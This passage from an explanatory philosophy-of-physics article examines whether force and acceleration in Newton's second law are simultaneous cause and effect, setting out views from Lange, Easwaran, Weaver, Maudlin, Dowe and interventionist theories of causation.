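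Using only earlier positions avoids this problem but creates another. A particle's position at noon helps determine the force on it, and so its acceleration, but it cannot affect an acceleration defined by earlier positions. One could define acceleration by earlier positions when it is a cause and by later ones when it is an effect. But then the acceleration caused by the force on a charge would not be the same acceleration that changes the charge's field. Lange therefore proposes that velocity is something like a disposition, such as fragility, which an object has at a moment because of what it would go on to do.

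Kenny Easwaran accepted a version of the split in 2014, defining velocity by earlier positions and acceleration by later velocities. In an idealized case, a force of 2 newtons switches on exactly at noon and acts on a 1-kilogram body at rest. The body's acceleration at noon is zero if calculated from earlier velocities and 2 metres per second per second if calculated from later ones. Only the second value fits $F = ma$, and it describes how the body moves after noon. On these definitions, the effect follows its cause with no gap between them, although both have the same time in the equation.

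Easwaran used this account to explain why the basic laws of physics contain second derivatives, such as acceleration, but hardly ever higher ones. Swanson (2019), in *On the Ostrogradski Instability; or, Why Physics Really Uses Second Derivatives*, objects to the scope and coherence of this explanation. Swanson's alternative, which doesn't involve causes, is that higher derivatives usually make empty space unstable in theories of interacting fields. If Swanson is right, the form of the laws is not evidence for Easwaran's view of causes.

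### Definitions, constraints and earlier states

The second law may also be just a definition of force, in which case it is no evidence that force causes anything. Huemer and Kovitz answer that the arrangement of bodies at a given moment would still determine their accelerations at that moment. In the particle example, combining the two equations eliminates the force and leaves $m\mathbf{a} = q(\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B})$, which still relates the fields to the acceleration at one moment.

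A more radical option is to treat the combined equation as a constraint, like Gauss's law, with no causal direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* traces doubts about causes in physics to Ernst Mach and Russell. One argument is that Newton's and Maxwell's laws work equally well in both directions of time, as LibreTexts' *Causality* points out. For example, in a reversed film of a ball in flight, the ball obeys the same laws and still accelerates downwards. If earlier motions cause later ones in the original, the later ones seem to cause the earlier ones in the reversed film.

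Weaver replies in *Causation in Physics* that the reversed flight is a different process with its own causes. No two events cause each other in either process, so there is no contradiction. This answers the argument but does not show that the law describes causes. The argument also has little bearing on the force on the ball and its acceleration, because neither comes first in either film.

In *No Place for Causes?*, Frisch also rejects several arguments that causation has no place in physics because causes and effects are asymmetric. In *Notes to Causation in Physics* (2020), Frisch points out that an encyclopedia entry's formulation of this asymmetry allows effects to be simultaneous with their causes. But according to Weaver, Frisch thinks that the equations of motion alone do not determine the causal structure. If they do not, $F = ma$ is compatible with simultaneous causation but is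 not sufficient evidence for it.

The cause may instead always be an earlier state. According to Weaver, the philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that the laws of nature produce later states from earlier ones, and that the cause of an event includes everything in the past from which light could have reached it. On this view, force and acceleration are two features of the present state, and their effects come later. When the 2-newton force switches on at noon, neither the body's position nor its velocity has changed yet. The body then moves 1 centimetre in the first tenth of a second.

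Kinsler (2011) calls an equation causal when a quantity's rate of change responds to its present surroundings. By this standard, Newton's second law describes how velocity responds to force, and a change in velocity takes time. The law is therefore an example of simultaneous causation only if the effect is the acceleration rather than the velocity.

### How theories of causation decide the case

Interventionists identify causes by what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves others alone. They have a good argument that acceleration can be the effect of a force. Suppose an electric field pulls a charged 1-kilogram body with a force of 2 newtons. Switching off the field reduces the acceleration from 2 metres per second squared to zero. Attaching a string that pulls back with 2 newtons also reduces the acceleration to zero, but leaves the electric force unchanged. The electric force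 therefore affects the acceleration, but the acceleration does not affect the electric force at that moment.

The test does not work for the total force, because any change in the acceleration of a body with fixed mass is also a change in the total force on it. Friend (2021) raises a related difficulty for interventionism, involving a variable and its rate of change. Changing a body's velocity for a while also changes its position, so it is unclear what leaving the position alone would mean. The same question arises for acceleration and velocity.

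Phil Dowe's theory, as Weaver describes it, instead puts the cause before the effect. Two objects interact causally when their paths through space and time meet and they exchange a conserved quantity, such as momentum. The exchange happens at one place and time, but the incoming process lies in its past and the outgoing process in its future, so cause and effect meet at the exchange without sharing any period of time. Maudlin's view also puts the cause earlier. Someone who agrees with Russell's 1912 article would hold that the equations contain no causes to put in order.

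Measurements of force and acceleration cannot decide between these theories, because they use the same equations and predict the same motions. The case against simultaneous causation between distant places assumes that no frame of reference is special and that nothing can affect its own past, and experiments can test these assumptions more directly. A reliable signal faster than light would show that at least one of them is false, but an influence that never carries a signal could depend on a special frame that no one could detect.
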